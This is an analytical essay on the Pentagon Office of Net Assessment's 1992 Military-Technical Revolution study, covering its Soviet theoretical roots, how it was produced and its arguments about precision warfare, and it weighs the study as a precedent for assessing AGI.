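# The 1992 Military-Technical Revolution Assessment as a Test Case for Assessing AGI

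## What net assessment is and why this case is compared with AGI

In July 1992 the Office of Net Assessment (ONA), a small group of analysts inside the Pentagon, circulated a study by Andrew Krepinevich, then a military assistant in the office. Krepinevich argued that precision weapons, sensors and information technology were beginning to change warfare as deeply as tanks and aircraft carriers had before the Second World War. A Washington think tank published the study in 2002 as *The Military-Technical Revolution*. People cite it as proof that a small office can recognise a military revolution early, which makes it an obvious precedent for assessing artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

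The praise calls for some caution because some of it comes from people close to the office. Krepinevich and Watts, two former staff of ONA's founding director, Andrew Marshall, wrote his biography, *The Last Warrior*. Its publisher credits Marshall with having "successfully used net assessment to anticipate" the revolution in precision warfare. Whether that is true depends on what net assessment is and what counts as anticipating a revolution.

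### How a net assessment works

*Director of Net Assessment* (2009), the Department of Defense directive that set out the office's duties, defined net assessment as a comparative analysis of the military, technological, political, economic and other factors behind the relative military capability of nations. The stated purpose of net assessment is to find problems and opportunities that deserve the attention of senior defence officials.

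"Net" has the same sense here as in "net profit", as Bracken (2006) explained in *Net Assessment*. An accountant subtracts costs from revenue, and a net assessor compares one side's forces, plans and habits with the other's to work out what the difference amounts to. Bracken's point was that a defence ministry can't be assumed to do this already, because big organisations break problems into pieces and may not put them back together. In Washington, the intelligence agencies and the military each guarded what they knew. During the 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Pentagon, overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat because nobody had told them how unreliable the engines on Soviet Bison and Bear bombers were. Not many of the aircraft could have reached the United States, but Pentagon readers of the RAND studies had no reason to suspect that anything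 was missing.

*Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) divides net assessment into trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios, and illustrates them with two imaginary neighbours, Green and Orange. Green buys combat aircraft for a decade but cannot afford guided munitions for them until its economy grows. Once it buys the munitions, it can suddenly strike with a precision that Orange cannot match. An assessor who follows long-term trends has some chance of foreseeing this. The assessor also reads Green's air doctrine for signs of a move from defence to attack, and notes that Orange is weaker in the air but stronger on land and at sea, which affects how each country would prepare for a war. Finally, the assessor projects the balance 20 to 25 years ahead and tests it in war games, where one team plays each side and a third team referees. The games are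 partly meant to keep assessors from assuming that an opponent thinks as they do.

Doctrine is on the list because counting weapons is a poor way to predict who wins. Marshall illustrated this in 1966 with the German attack of 1940, which beat French and British forces that were no weaker on paper. Organisations matter for a similar reason. Bracken noted that Soviet design bureaus with political influence got more than their share of the defence budget, and that Western analysts were therefore wrong to read a careful master plan into Soviet weapons programmes.

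The long time span also helps analysts notice gradual changes. Bracken observed in 2006 that China had gone from almost no missiles facing Taiwan to more than 800 in twenty years, although the change in any single year was small. Officials who focus on the news cycle, or on the four or eight years of a presidency, tend to miss such changes.

### The office

President Richard Nixon was dissatisfied with what the intelligence agencies told him about Soviet forces, so in November 1971 he created a net assessment group on the staff of the National Security Council. Marshall, an economist who had joined RAND in 1949, led the group and then moved to the Pentagon as director of net assessment in October 1973, the year usually given for ONA's founding. He stayed until 2015. In *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973), the National Security Council ordered the first study, a comparison of what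 it cost each superpower to produce, maintain and operate similar forces. It became a study of the two armies. After that, the office's main Cold War products were assessments of the nuclear balance and of the balance between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Central Europe. The office produced only about twenty-five net assessments over the years, according to The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, most of them highly classified and written mainly for the secretary of defense. Krepinevich, defending the office in CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), counted a dozen or so staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million. A New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) put the office's cost at $10 million to $20 million a year, against $850 billion for the Pentagon as a whole. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed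 in March 2025 but asked for a plan to rebuild it, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025).

### Diagnosis and advice

Marshall wanted his assessors to diagnose problems and leave the remedies to others. In an April 1973 memorandum quoted by Skypek, he listed the questions they should answer: whether the United States had a problem, how big it was, whether it was getting better or worse, and what caused it. Skypek compares the assessor to a physician, who has more treatments to choose from after an early diagnosis.

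Bracken explains the restraint by saying that choosing a strategy is the policymaker's job. There was probably a bureaucratic reason too. In 1973 Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that civilians should not produce military assessments at all. The deputy secretary of defense, William Clements, backed Marshall but wanted the office to diagnose and not duplicate work others were already doing. An office of a dozen people probably would not have lasted long if it had told the Army and Navy what to buy. But its findings went straight to the Pentagon's leaders, so nobody in between could block them or water them down.

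Critics doubt that the restraint was real. The review in The National Interest accepts that Marshall disclaimed concrete advice, but argues that he had a consistent policy agenda, which was to prepare the United States for a long rivalry with the Soviet Union in which it should be ready to use force to win. Marshall's own recollections partly support the critics. In his foreword to the 2002 edition of Krepinevich's study, he recalled that the office had once concluded that further American investment in certain weapons would usefully worry Moscow, which amounts to a recommendation. The same foreword lists four questions that the 1992 study put to senior officials. Each of the first three is followed by a parenthesis beginning "perhaps", with ideas such as experimental units or new career paths for innovative officers. So the office seems to have followed the rule more in form than in spirit,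 giving the secretary of defense a problem and some hints but leaving the decision to the secretary.

Marshall also wrote that the 1992 study was not typical of his office. It used very little classified information and involved speculation about the future, whereas the Cold War assessments had compared existing forces. Its success or failure is therefore imperfect evidence about net assessment as a method, and better evidence about what a well-placed office can do outside its usual routine.

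### What AGI means

In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They acknowledge that the term is contested and that some researchers avoid it.

The idea of AGI has an older connection with defence. *AGI*, a short briefing from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, includes a definition from Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that people could use in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where they would otherwise need human intelligence.

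The two definitions set different tests. Negele and colleagues ask what the systems can do compared with people at work. Gubrud asked whether an army or a factory could put them in a person's place. Neither definition requires that any army has actually done so, and for a defence analyst that gap is important, because Krepinevich's central argument in 1992 was that new technology does not make a revolution until armed forces find new ways to fight with it and reorganise themselves accordingly. On that reasoning AGI could exist in a company's data centre for some time before it changed the military balance. (It might also change the balance by other routes, through economic growth for instance.)

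Some people define AGI by its economic effects instead. METR mentions thresholds of $100 billion in profits and of 10 per cent growth in the world economy. Two analysts who agree on every fact about the machines could still disagree by years about when AGI will arrive, because they define it differently.

### Four things an assessment can get right

An assessment can be right about whether a change is coming, what the change consists of, when it will arrive, and how to make institutions act on it. It can be right about some of these and wrong about others, and saying that ONA "got the revolution right" doesn't distinguish between them.

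Seeing that a change is coming may be the easiest of these, because often few others are looking. Bracken tells a story about Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist, who told a Pentagon audience in the 1970s that he and his colleagues were the world's experts on ending a nuclear war. When an official asked how that could be, Kahn replied that he had put two junior people on the question for a couple of days, which was more thought than the whole Department of Defense had given it. An office deserves credit for looking where nobody else is looking, so it matters whether others had already looked. In this case, Marshall says in his foreword that Soviet military theorists had.

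Correctly predicting how war will change is harder than predicting that it will, but easier to check, because it means naming the weapons, the ways of fighting and the countries that will master them. In Krepinevich's account of the years between the world wars, for example, Germany adapted to mechanised land warfare far better than France, Britain or the Soviet Union, but failed to make full use of new technology for strategic bombing.

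In the 1992 study, Krepinevich expected the new methods to replace the old over several decades and wrote that it was not clear how quickly this would happen. A forecast this loose is hard to prove wrong, but it still had practical consequences, because an official who hears "several decades" will reasonably give other things priority.

Whether institutions act on an assessment may depend less on the quality of the analysis than on who reads it. Skypek found that ONA's influence rose and fell with the secretary of defense. Under Harold Brown, in the late 1970s, its assessments of the nuclear balance went to the White House and fed into a presidential directive on nuclear targeting. Under Caspar Weinberger, Brown's successor, the office had much less effect, although the director and the method were the same. Marshall said that the purpose of the 1992 assessment was to clarify and highlight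 the issues that senior officials would have to manage, so he more or less invited people to judge it by whether those officials then managed them, even though the office avoided prescription.

Krepinevich's own list of objectives was close to this one. He set out to judge whether a revolution was under way, what its nature was, how far it had progressed, who might compete in it, and what issues it raised for defence leaders. Keeping the four kinds of success separate matters for AGI because an analyst could easily achieve one without the others. By 2025 many people were saying that AGI was coming, but far fewer had said how it would affect a particular military balance or what a defence ministry should have ready by a particular year.

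### Two differences that could spoil the comparison

The most obvious difference is pace. Krepinevich's historical yardsticks were the shift from trench to mechanised warfare, which took a generation, and the arrival of nuclear weapons and doctrine, which took 10 to 15 years. He warned that the intervals between revolutions might shorten as technology sped up. Negele and colleagues, writing in December 2025, thought AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or possibly sooner, so their window fits inside one of ONA's ordinary 20-to-25-year scenarios. METR describes how progress could quicken further if AI systems short of AGI take over much of the research that improves AI. The 1992 study took about a year from its formal start to its circulation, which is a much larger share of a five-year transition than of one lasting several decades.

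The other difference is who builds the technology. The American military had itself started the changes that interested Marshall in the 1970s. AGI is a stated goal of several private companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are among the few "frontier labs" that build the most capable models. The 2009 directive let ONA's director obtain reports and information for the office's work, but it applied to the Pentagon's own components, which do not include the frontier labs. Even inside the Pentagon, the armed services were sometimes reluctant to give a civilian office material that reflected badly on American forces, according to Skypek, who cites the former ONA assistant Eliot Cohen. For AGI, companies with commercial secrets to protect hold much of what an assessor would need to know about the American side. The heads of those companies, who do not work for the secretary of defense,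 would also be among the people who have to act on the diagnosis.

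## 1975–1990: Soviet theorists describe a change that American weapons had begun

American aircraft used many laser-guided bombs in the last year of the war in Vietnam. One crew member pointed a laser at the target, and the bomb steered towards the reflected light. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013) cites Air Force figures showing that aircraft dropped nearly 10,500 of these bombs in the thirteen months from February 1972. More than 5,100 were direct hits, and half of a further 4,000 landed within 25 feet of the target. F-4 fighters dropped most of the bombs in a dive, so the crews still had to fly to the target and find it by eye.

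In 1975 the Long Range Research and Development Planning Program, a study of new technology for the Pentagon, ended with a report arguing that conventional weapons with "near zero miss" could often replace nuclear ones. A nuclear warhead can destroy a bridge without landing very near it, but a missile that hits the bridge needs only ordinary explosive. The report's primary drafter was Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist and friend of Marshall's, according to *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), a study for ONA by CSBA, the think tank that had published Krepinevich's assessment. The Pentagon took another quarter of a century to formally embrace the idea.

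A more immediate result was Assault Breaker, a programme that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, started in 1978. Its engineers wanted to hit moving tanks far behind an enemy's front line, and by December 1982 tests in New Mexico had shown this was feasible. William Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in 1978 that precision-guided weapons had "the potential for revolutionizing warfare". Adamsky (2010), in *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, quotes the remark but thinks the Pentagon's main aim was more modest. Perry hoped the United States could stop matching the Soviet Union tank for tank and compete where it had a lasting technical lead.

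### From radar to missile

Soviet officers called a system of this kind a reconnaissance-strike complex, and Assault Breaker was one of their standard examples. An aircraft would use a radar called Pave Mover to detect moving vehicles deep in enemy territory. The crew would report the vehicles to a command post, where computers would help identify the targets, choose a weapon for each and calculate the firing data. One of the programme's two types of missile, with ranges of 100 and 120 kilometres, would then fly to the target area and release guided submunitions, small warheads that steer themselves towards individual vehicles.

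*Recce-Strike Complexes in Soviet Theory and Practice* (Vego, 1990), a study for the US Army based on open Soviet and Western sources, lists four components of a recce-strike complex: an automated reconnaissance system, a mobile control centre, precision weapons, and a means of determining the complex's own exact position. The last one matters because an error in the launcher's measured position would send the missile off target.

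Much of the gain was in time. Armies had been used to reconnoitring a target twice, once before planning an attack and again just before making it, and a tank unit could move away in the interval. In the scheme that Vego described, no more than six to ten minutes should pass between identifying a target and destroying it, and in good conditions artillery shells might land within two. Nor was the complex a permanent unit. Commanders would put one together for a particular task, and the same radar might serve two complexes at once. (Soviet writers had a separate term, reconnaissance-fire complex, for the version built around artillery.)

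### The threat to the second echelon

A Soviet offensive in Central Europe would have depended on troops who were far from the front when it began. Adamsky's companion chapter, *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, traces this to a problem of the 1960s. Soviet forces had to spread out to survive nuclear attack, but they also had to mass to break through NATO's defences. The General Staff therefore planned to attack in several waves, or echelons. The first would open gaps, and the second would move quickly through them and end up so close to NATO's troops that NATO could not use its nuclear weapons.

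In the mid-1970s NATO and the US Army concluded that their existing defences could not stop a Soviet attack in which a first echelon opened gaps and a second moved through them. In 1982 the US Army adopted AirLand Battle, a doctrine for striking the second echelon before it arrived, and NATO developed a similar one called Follow-on Forces Attack. If either worked, NATO could stop the attack without using nuclear weapons.

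The Soviet worry was also financial. Moscow had been investing in tanks, armoured vehicles and tactical aircraft since the late 1960s, and by the late 1970s its commanders thought the balance in Europe had moved in their favour. Watts argues that American precision weapons threatened to make that investment obsolete. Soviet writers put the chance of destroying a target, moving or stationary, with a single precision shot at 0.6 to 0.9. They also expected destruction to reach ten times deeper than on the Eastern Front in the Second World War.

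### The Soviet theory

In 1992 Krepinevich attributed Soviet theorists' interest in the military-technical revolution partly to their anxiety about American programmes such as Assault Breaker. Adamsky distinguishes two Soviet debates. The first began around the mid-1970s, before the new Western doctrines existed, and was about, in general terms, how scientific progress would change war. The second grew from the late 1970s and was about how to counter NATO. He thinks neither debate alone would have produced the finished theory.

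The general debate rested on Soviet forecasters' view that warfare had already changed fundamentally twice in the twentieth century, first with motor vehicles and aircraft and then with nuclear weapons and missiles. They believed that microelectronics, lasers and guided weapons were bringing about a third change, which they called a military-technical revolution (MTR) or a revolution in military affairs. They assumed that both sides would acquire the new equipment at about the same rate, and that the advantage would go to whichever side first understood how to use it.

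Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in 1977, promoted officers who wrote about technology and future war, and insisted that adjusting existing methods would no longer be enough. In May 1984 he wrote in *Red Star*, the armed forces' newspaper, that new non-nuclear weapons could increase the destructive potential of conventional arms "by at least an order of magnitude", or tenfold, bringing their effects closer to those of weapons of mass destruction. The claim covered fuel-air explosives as well as precision weapons, so it was only partly about accuracy. Ogarkov also had an interest in making this forecast, since the General Staff was pressing for a larger military budget. Krepinevich's 1992 assessment used the same multiple for possible future growth in military capability.

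According to Krepinevich's summary, Soviet writers expected the change to come in two stages. In the first, armies would come to depend on gathering and moving information about targets quickly, with more use of satellites, unmanned systems and automation. The second would bring lasers, particle beams, high-powered microwaves and robotics. Even the first stage would turn entire countries into battlefields and shorten warning times so much that a defender who waited for the attack might already have lost. Some Soviet theorists concluded that a defender might have to strike first.

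Ogarkov also tested the ideas in the Zapad-83 manoeuvres, where Soviet forces practised for a war in which both sides had precision weapons and rehearsed commanding their own reconnaissance-strike complexes. But he had quarrelled with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over Afghanistan and procurement, and in September 1984 he lost his post as chief of the General Staff. The Soviet Union never put the theory fully into practice, which Adamsky attributes partly to economics. Ogarkov had written in the mid-1980s that there were too few of the new weapons to begin reorganising the forces, and under Mikhail Gorbachev the political leadership would not pay for them.

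### What ONA did with it

Like ONA, the CIA knew of the Soviet theories. It translated a major Soviet book on the subject in 1974 and had translations from the General Staff's classified journal. By the early 1980s its analysts were correctly describing the reconnaissance-strike complex, including its sensors and command post. Yet in an estimate that Adamsky quotes, they expected no new technology or combination of technologies "to revolutionize modern warfare" in the foreseeable future. They treated the Soviet writings as evidence about Soviet weapons and hardly considered that the theorists might be right about war in general.

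Marshall read the material differently, partly because he read it himself instead of relying on official summaries. In the 1970s he had hired specialists to interview Soviet émigrés, whom the intelligence agencies generally dismissed as too biased to be useful. In 1982 he wrote that an American study of the strategic balance should include the best possible approximation of a Soviet one, with Soviet scenarios and measures of success. This approach made Soviet military journals a natural place for him to look for new ideas about war.

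Marshall first used the Soviet writings to compete with the Soviet Union. By his account, ONA noticed them in the mid-to-late 1970s and favoured further investment in the reconnaissance-strike complexes at their centre, in order to worry Moscow. The scheme required only that Soviet leaders believe the theory, whether or not it was true. Adamsky finds the same reasoning among senior Pentagon officials in the early 1980s, so it is hard to tell how much ONA's advice added. He regards this reasoning as ordinary arms-race thinking and a sign that the Pentagon had missed the larger point.

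That point reached a wider audience through the Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy, a panel of senior figures led by Wohlstetter and Fred Iklé, then the Pentagon's under secretary for policy. Its members wrote in *Discriminate Deterrence* (1988) that the Soviet military "appears to have concluded that revolutionary changes in the nature of war will result" from new technology. They complained that for twenty years the Pentagon had been too slow to acquire accurate long-range weapons, and said it would need tens of thousands. They were less perceptive about Soviet industry. A few years after Ogarkov had lamented that he could not get enough of the new weapons, they warned that Soviet research might erode the American lead in quality.

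Marshall and Charles Wolf, an economist at RAND, chaired the commission's working group on the future security environment, which looked twenty years ahead. The group picked out three developments, including a period of major change in warfare. According to Adamsky, it found that Soviet and American experts listed roughly the same important technologies. The Americans tended to ask whether each device would work, what it would cost and when it would be ready. Soviet writers assumed that whole families of new weapons would eventually arrive and asked what fighting would then be like. Marshall and Wolf allowed that the Soviet theorists might be right, in which case the effect on American forces could in some respects be greater than that of nuclear weapons.

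### Who had the idea first

The historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray credit Marshall and his staff with first recognising the importance of the Soviet writings and introducing the idea of such revolutions to the American defence community. Adamsky largely agrees, but his evidence complicates the claim. He names General William Odom as one of the few American analysts who took the Soviet theory seriously as a theory. He also reports a general view that Wohlstetter was the first senior American defence figure to see how far accurate weapons would change war. Marshall supported Wohlstetter's campaign on the subject through the 1980s and became its leading advocate only towards the end of the decade.

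The historian Azar Gat raises a different objection: the Americans had a theory of their own. AirLand Battle and NATO's counterpart were ideas about how to fight with the new technology, and they were being developed in the 1970s, at the same time as the Soviet work. Adamsky calls this persuasive but replies that American officers saw the new weapons as a way to make existing forces more effective, and drew no conclusions about reorganising those forces or about the nature of war. The reply seems right about most of the Pentagon, though Perry's 1978 remark shows that at least one official had thought of the word "revolution" independently of the Soviet theorists.

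Soviet authors attributed the reconnaissance-strike complex to the US military, and a Soviet military dictionary classed it as a foreign term. American specialists insisted that the concept was purely Soviet and had no equivalent in their own vocabulary. Secrecy may partly explain the disagreement, because Vego found that Soviet authors never wrote directly about their own systems and discussed American ones instead. But some American sources thought the Soviets had overinterpreted the Assault Breaker tests. The Americans had built the parts and tested them together for one job, stopping tanks in Germany, whereas Soviet officers described the combination as a general way of waging war.

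The Soviet and American conclusions were not independent, which makes the evidence for a revolution weaker than it might appear. Soviet theorists took American weapons programmes as confirmation of their forecasts, and ONA then took those forecasts as a reason to think the programmes were revolutionary. Krepinevich seems to have recognised the problem, since he wrote in 1992 that Americans would have to think the matter through for themselves before deciding how many of the Russian premises to accept.

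ONA's share of the theory was therefore small. American engineers and planners supplied the weapons and the idea that accuracy could replace nuclear explosives. The Soviet General Staff and its theorists originated the claim that these weapons were a break in the history of war, and the argument that new ways of fighting and new organisation would decide who benefited. Adamsky reports that Marshall first encountered the comparison with the 1920s and 1930s, on which the 1992 assessment relies heavily, through Soviet writings.

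## 1990–1993: How the assessment was made and what it argued

On 19 December 1990, while American forces were gathering in the Persian Gulf for war with Iraq, Marshall held a meeting on how to assess the post-war world. He said he wanted to move beyond comparisons of American and Soviet forces, although the Soviet Union would not dissolve for another year. Two days later he asked Krepinevich, who had recently joined the office, to think about how military competition might change. The questions were what the United States would be competing against if Soviet power kept shrinking, how deadly conventional war was becoming, and how fast-moving technology would change ideas about fighting.

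They talked again on 24 January 1991, a week into the air campaign against Iraq. Marshall wanted to know how they would recognise a new blitzkrieg, the combination of tanks, aircraft and radio with which Germany beat France in 1940. He also asked whether they could judge the size of such a change as well as its form. Such changes had usually surprised armed forces, and he did not want this one to surprise the Pentagon.

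The assessment formally began on 1 August 1991, when Marshall met with a small group of advisers. He was not sure that such an assessment was possible, but the advisers thought the subject was too important to ignore. Marshall agreed and chose Krepinevich to lead and write the assessment. According to CSBA's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, the aim was to explore whether the Soviet theorists were right.

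### The panels and the memorandum

One person or a small group normally produced an ONA assessment. For this one, Marshall's office formed many panels, and Krepinevich chaired meetings of experts from inside and outside the Defense Department. He also met Marshall often and spent much of his time studying earlier changes in warfare. Marshall wrote in his 2002 foreword that he also hoped the panels would produce a shared vocabulary for discussing future war. The people the office consulted might therefore also spread the idea.

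In his cover memorandum of July 1992, which the Pentagon later released with Krepinevich's original text, Marshall mentioned a "surprising degree of consensus" that a revolution had begun. He added that Desert Storm, the campaign against Iraq, had played a major role in creating that consensus. The inquiry began before the campaign, so the war did not give Marshall the idea. But the experts who endorsed it had just watched the United States win easily with the weapons in question, which makes their agreement weaker as evidence.

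The panels had also thought far less about war at sea, in space or at very long range than about war in a large theatre on land and in the air. Marshall suspected that others were doing more than the panels had noticed. He wrote that he had only recently learned of the Navy's new doctrine command and its new organisation for space and electronic warfare.

The study contained little secret information, but the Pentagon did not at first release all of it. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, requested the document in 1995 and received an incomplete copy in February 1997. Most of its paragraphs are marked unclassified. Compared with the 2002 edition, the copy is missing a passage on the limits of American sensors, the names of possible competitors, and much of the closing section for senior officials. Germany and Japan, both allies, were at the top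 of the list of competitors, so diplomacy may explain the missing names better than military secrecy does.

Marshall sent the study to the secretary and deputy secretary of defense through the under secretary for policy. A covering sheet dated 15 July 1992 gave its purpose as "information", so no decision was required. He urged them to read the four-page issues section at the end and offered to meet them about it.

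Krepinevich completed a second, more comprehensive version in July 1993. A month later Marshall wrote an eight-page memorandum on military revolutions, which Lawrence (2025) has made available in *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions*. Marshall wrote that the most important task for the next few years, while the country faced no large immediate challenge, was to search more actively for long-term changes in doctrine, operational concepts and organisation. The office later replaced "military-technical revolution" with "revolution in military affairs", mainly because some readers had taken the older term to mean only a revolution in technology.

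### Why technology was not enough

Krepinevich identified four elements of a military-technical revolution. Engineers develop new technology, and armed forces build it into military systems. Officers then work out new operational concepts, or ways to fight with those systems, and adapt their organisations to carry them out. A revolution has occurred when the combination fundamentally changes how forces fight.

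His best evidence came from countries that had some of the elements in the 1920s and 1930s but lacked others. France, like Germany, had tanks, aircraft and radios in 1940, but it had prepared to use them to fight the First World War more effectively. Britain had led in mechanised warfare during that war, and J.F.C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart described armoured warfare of the German kind before the Germans practised it, but the British army did not reorganise to fight that way.

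The same thing happened at sea. The Royal Air Force controlled the aircraft on British carriers, making them "tenants" on the Royal Navy's ships, and British carrier aviation developed slowly. American naval officers expected to fight across the Pacific, where they would need air power far from any base. They judged a carrier by how many flights it could launch, while British officers cared more about detecting threats to battleships.

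Krepinevich acknowledged that organisation was only part of the explanation. After its losses in the First World War, Britain did not want to send another large army to the Continent, and its leaders saw the island as a huge aircraft carrier. Germany could not avoid a land war and had to win one quickly. The Treaty of Versailles had limited its army to 100,000 men and taken away its tanks and aircraft, so German officers had no old equipment to protect and plenty of time to think. Geography and defeat may account for some of the difference he attributed to innovation.

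### Magnitude, not speed

Krepinevich defined a revolutionary change by its size, and said it may take decades. He restated the point in *Cavalry to Computer* (The National Interest, 1994) by comparing such a change to water, which cools gradually but turns to ice only at 32 degrees Fahrenheit. In the same way, small advances accumulate until the old ways of thinking about war and measuring military strength no longer work.

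FitzSimonds and van Tol, two naval commanders on ONA's staff, illustrated this in 1994 with a complaint from the early days of armoured steamships. Britain had possessed 149 first-class warships ready for use, and now it had two, the *Warrior* and her sister ship. The others had not sunk, but they no longer counted as first-class.

In the 1992 assessment, Krepinevich thought military capabilities might grow by an order of magnitude or more over those of similar forces in the previous 10 to 20 years. He did not say what he was measuring, and by his own account a revolution changes the measures. It is easy to check whether an air force needs a tenth as many bombs to destroy a bridge, but nobody knows how to calculate a tenfold gain in the ability to win a war.

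What counts as one revolution is also a matter of judgement. In 1992 Krepinevich found at least two earlier ones in the twentieth century and probably two in the nineteenth. In his 1994 article he counted as many as ten since the fourteenth century. The longer period explains at least part of the difference, but the definition includes no rule for where one revolution ends and the next begins. His claim that the intervals between revolutions were getting shorter depends on such a rule.

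### Four patterns from history

Krepinevich drew four patterns from these cases. In the American Civil War, both sides were slow to understand how rifled weapons, railways and the telegraph had changed warfare. Generals who kept to Napoleonic tactics lost huge numbers of men at Fredericksburg and Gettysburg. By 1864 both armies were digging in, and neither had gained a major advantage from the new technology.

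Blitzkrieg was the opposite case. Germany saw possibilities that its rivals missed, and it dominated land warfare from 1939 to 1942. The United States and Japan both recognised the potential of carrier aviation, so although war at sea changed as much as war on land, neither navy became as dominant as the German army had been.

Nuclear weapons were a different case, because their value was so obvious that every country with the need and the means soon tried to get them. Krepinevich suggested that HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, might be another such case.

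He did not say which pattern he expected next, though the value of an early assessment depends on it. An early assessment could decide the outcome in a case like blitzkrieg, and it could keep a navy from falling behind in a case like carrier aviation. Governments hardly needed an office to recognize that nuclear weapons had changed warfare, so an early assessment would have added less in that case.

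### The early 1920s

Krepinevich compared 1992 to the early 1920s. In both periods, the United States had no clear enemy and little money for defence, and its officers had no clear idea of how or when the new form of warfare would mature. Marshall chose this period partly because American military institutions had changed fairly little since then, so studies of their best innovators might still be useful.

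To place 1992 on this timeline, Krepinevich dated each element separately. The technology began with the transistor, around 1950. The systems appeared in the 1960s and early 1970s, with reliable missiles, military satellites and guided bombs. New operations appeared, "at least in part", in the Gulf War, where the Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex may have first appeared in combat. He compared the war to the Battle of Cambrai in 1917, where British tanks gave an early indication of what massed armour could do; no equivalent of the fall of France in 1940 had yet occurred.

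Krepinevich thought the revolution was still under way, even after such a one-sided victory. American forces had needed almost six months to connect their systems, and even then they achieved only a fraction of what was possible. They had trouble finding mobile Scud missiles and judging what their bombs had destroyed. The Iraqis had also neglected many simple countermeasures that a later enemy would probably use.

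He also pointed out that the comparison with the 1920s was uncomfortable for the United States, which, like France and Britain in 1918, had just won a war and owned a great deal of equipment that had helped it win. So far it had clung to its Cold War forces. By this reading, it was more likely to repeat the French mistake than the German success.

The analogy also has a logical problem. We call the early 1920s the start of a revolution because we know what happened in 1940. An analyst in 1992 couldn't know what would follow, and a promising new way of fighting that never led to a revolution would look much the same in its first years. So the analogy can't show that a revolution has begun, though it can suggest what to do if one has.

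### How long it would take

Krepinevich wrote that the change could continue for "another one or two decades". Elsewhere in the text he estimated that the transition would take 10 to 20 years or longer, and his opening sentence referred to several decades. The narrowest of these estimates puts the end of the transition between 2002 and 2012.

Marshall later gave longer estimates. In a May 1994 memorandum, reprinted as *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), he wrote of a revolution that might occur over the next 20 to 30 years, which moved the window to between 2014 and 2024. According to *Signs of a Revolution* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told the Senate Armed Services Committee a year later that his office was investigating whether one would come over the next "twenty to fifty years", which extended the outer limit to 2045.

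He also seems to have become less confident. The 1992 covering sheet cited a strong consensus that a revolution was under way, while the 1994 memorandum called it "a hypothesis or conjecture", though a plausible one. Caution is reasonable, but a forecast whose end date moves back by decades within three years gives planners little help in timing purchases.

### Information, missiles and simulation

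Krepinevich named three kinds of technology behind the change. The most important was the growing ability to collect and process information and send it to the people who needed it, while denying the enemy the same ability. He called the resulting advantage an "information gap".

Analysts would use this ability in peacetime to build a profile of a possible enemy. They would identify the targets that a function such as electricity supply or army command depended on, and work out how many an attacker would have to damage before the function failed. The most valuable targets made up the country's "centre of gravity", whose destruction would leave it unable or unwilling to resist. The Americans had spent years looking for such weak points when bombing Germany and North Vietnam. Krepinevich conceded that finding them was "easier said than done", since even in 1991 the Americans had been surprised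 by how much they did not know about Iraq's missiles and nuclear facilities.

The second kind of technology was long-range guided weapons, the most mature of the three. With enough of them and good information, an attacker could hit targets all over a country at once. Traditionally an army had to defeat the forces in front of it before reaching anything more valuable, but now it might go straight for what Krepinevich called the enemy's "jugular".

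Simulation was the more surprising choice. He included flight simulators, the software engineers use to design aircraft, and SIMNET, a DARPA network that let crews in different places fight on the same virtual battlefield. Forces that depended on close cooperation would need a lot of practice, and there was too little time, money and land for enough full-scale exercises. Commanders could try many ideas on a computer, discard the bad ones and test the rest in the field. They could also compare forms of organisation before adopting one. He warned, however, that people could rig a simulation to get the answer they wanted, and that some had done so.

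### Hiders and finders

If sensors could find almost anything and missiles could reach it, survival would depend on staying hidden. Krepinevich described future war as a competition between "hiders" and "finders". The finders would connect satellites, unmanned aircraft and computers to long-range weapons. The hiders would use decoys, tunnels, jamming and constant movement, which the finders would try to overcome.

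From this contest he worked out which weapons had a future. "Sunrise" systems would tend to be small and stealthy, and would give up armour for mobility. They would fire at targets beyond the crew's line of sight and depend on a network for much of their effect. Their design would let forces add new electronics quickly. They would be more automated to save time, and some would disable an enemy's equipment without destroying it.

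"Sunset" systems were those that were easy to see, slow to move, hard to connect to a network or dependent on a large supply organisation. Krepinevich named four:

- Tanks and other heavy armour would move from the centre of land warfare to a supporting role, because an army with better information would rather shoot from far away than close with the enemy.
- Manned aircraft would lose some of their work to cruise missiles and unmanned aircraft, especially attacks on fixed targets.
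- Aircraft carriers and other large warships would be easier to find and hit. Some surface ships might become little more than "barges" for missiles, perhaps travelling partly under water.
- Large satellites would attract attack as armed forces came to rely on them, so smaller and more numerous ones would have to replace them in the long term.

He qualified all this, most carefully in the case of tanks. Someone would still have to take and hold ground. Israeli troops on the Golan Heights and American troops on the border between the two Koreas could not retreat to gain room for long-range fire. A weaker enemy would also try to "hug" American forces, getting so close that they had to fight at short range.

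He also did not want the Pentagon to scrap its sunset systems soon. The United States had no peer competitor, by which he meant a state both able and trying to master the whole of the new warfare. Its existing weapons were better than those of any likely enemy, and their replacements might be obsolete within a few years. A force that mixed old and new systems could also work well, as Germany's did in 1940, when only some of its divisions were armoured.

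### A campaign under the new rules

Under the new operational concepts, a campaign might open by disrupting the enemy's information, with electronic, missile and special forces attacks on its satellites and communications. At about the same time, long-range weapons would strike the enemy's centre of gravity. Ground troops would add their own long-range fire and use their tanks and helicopters as a screen, as cavalry once did. They would advance in strength only when the enemy could no longer see or coordinate much.

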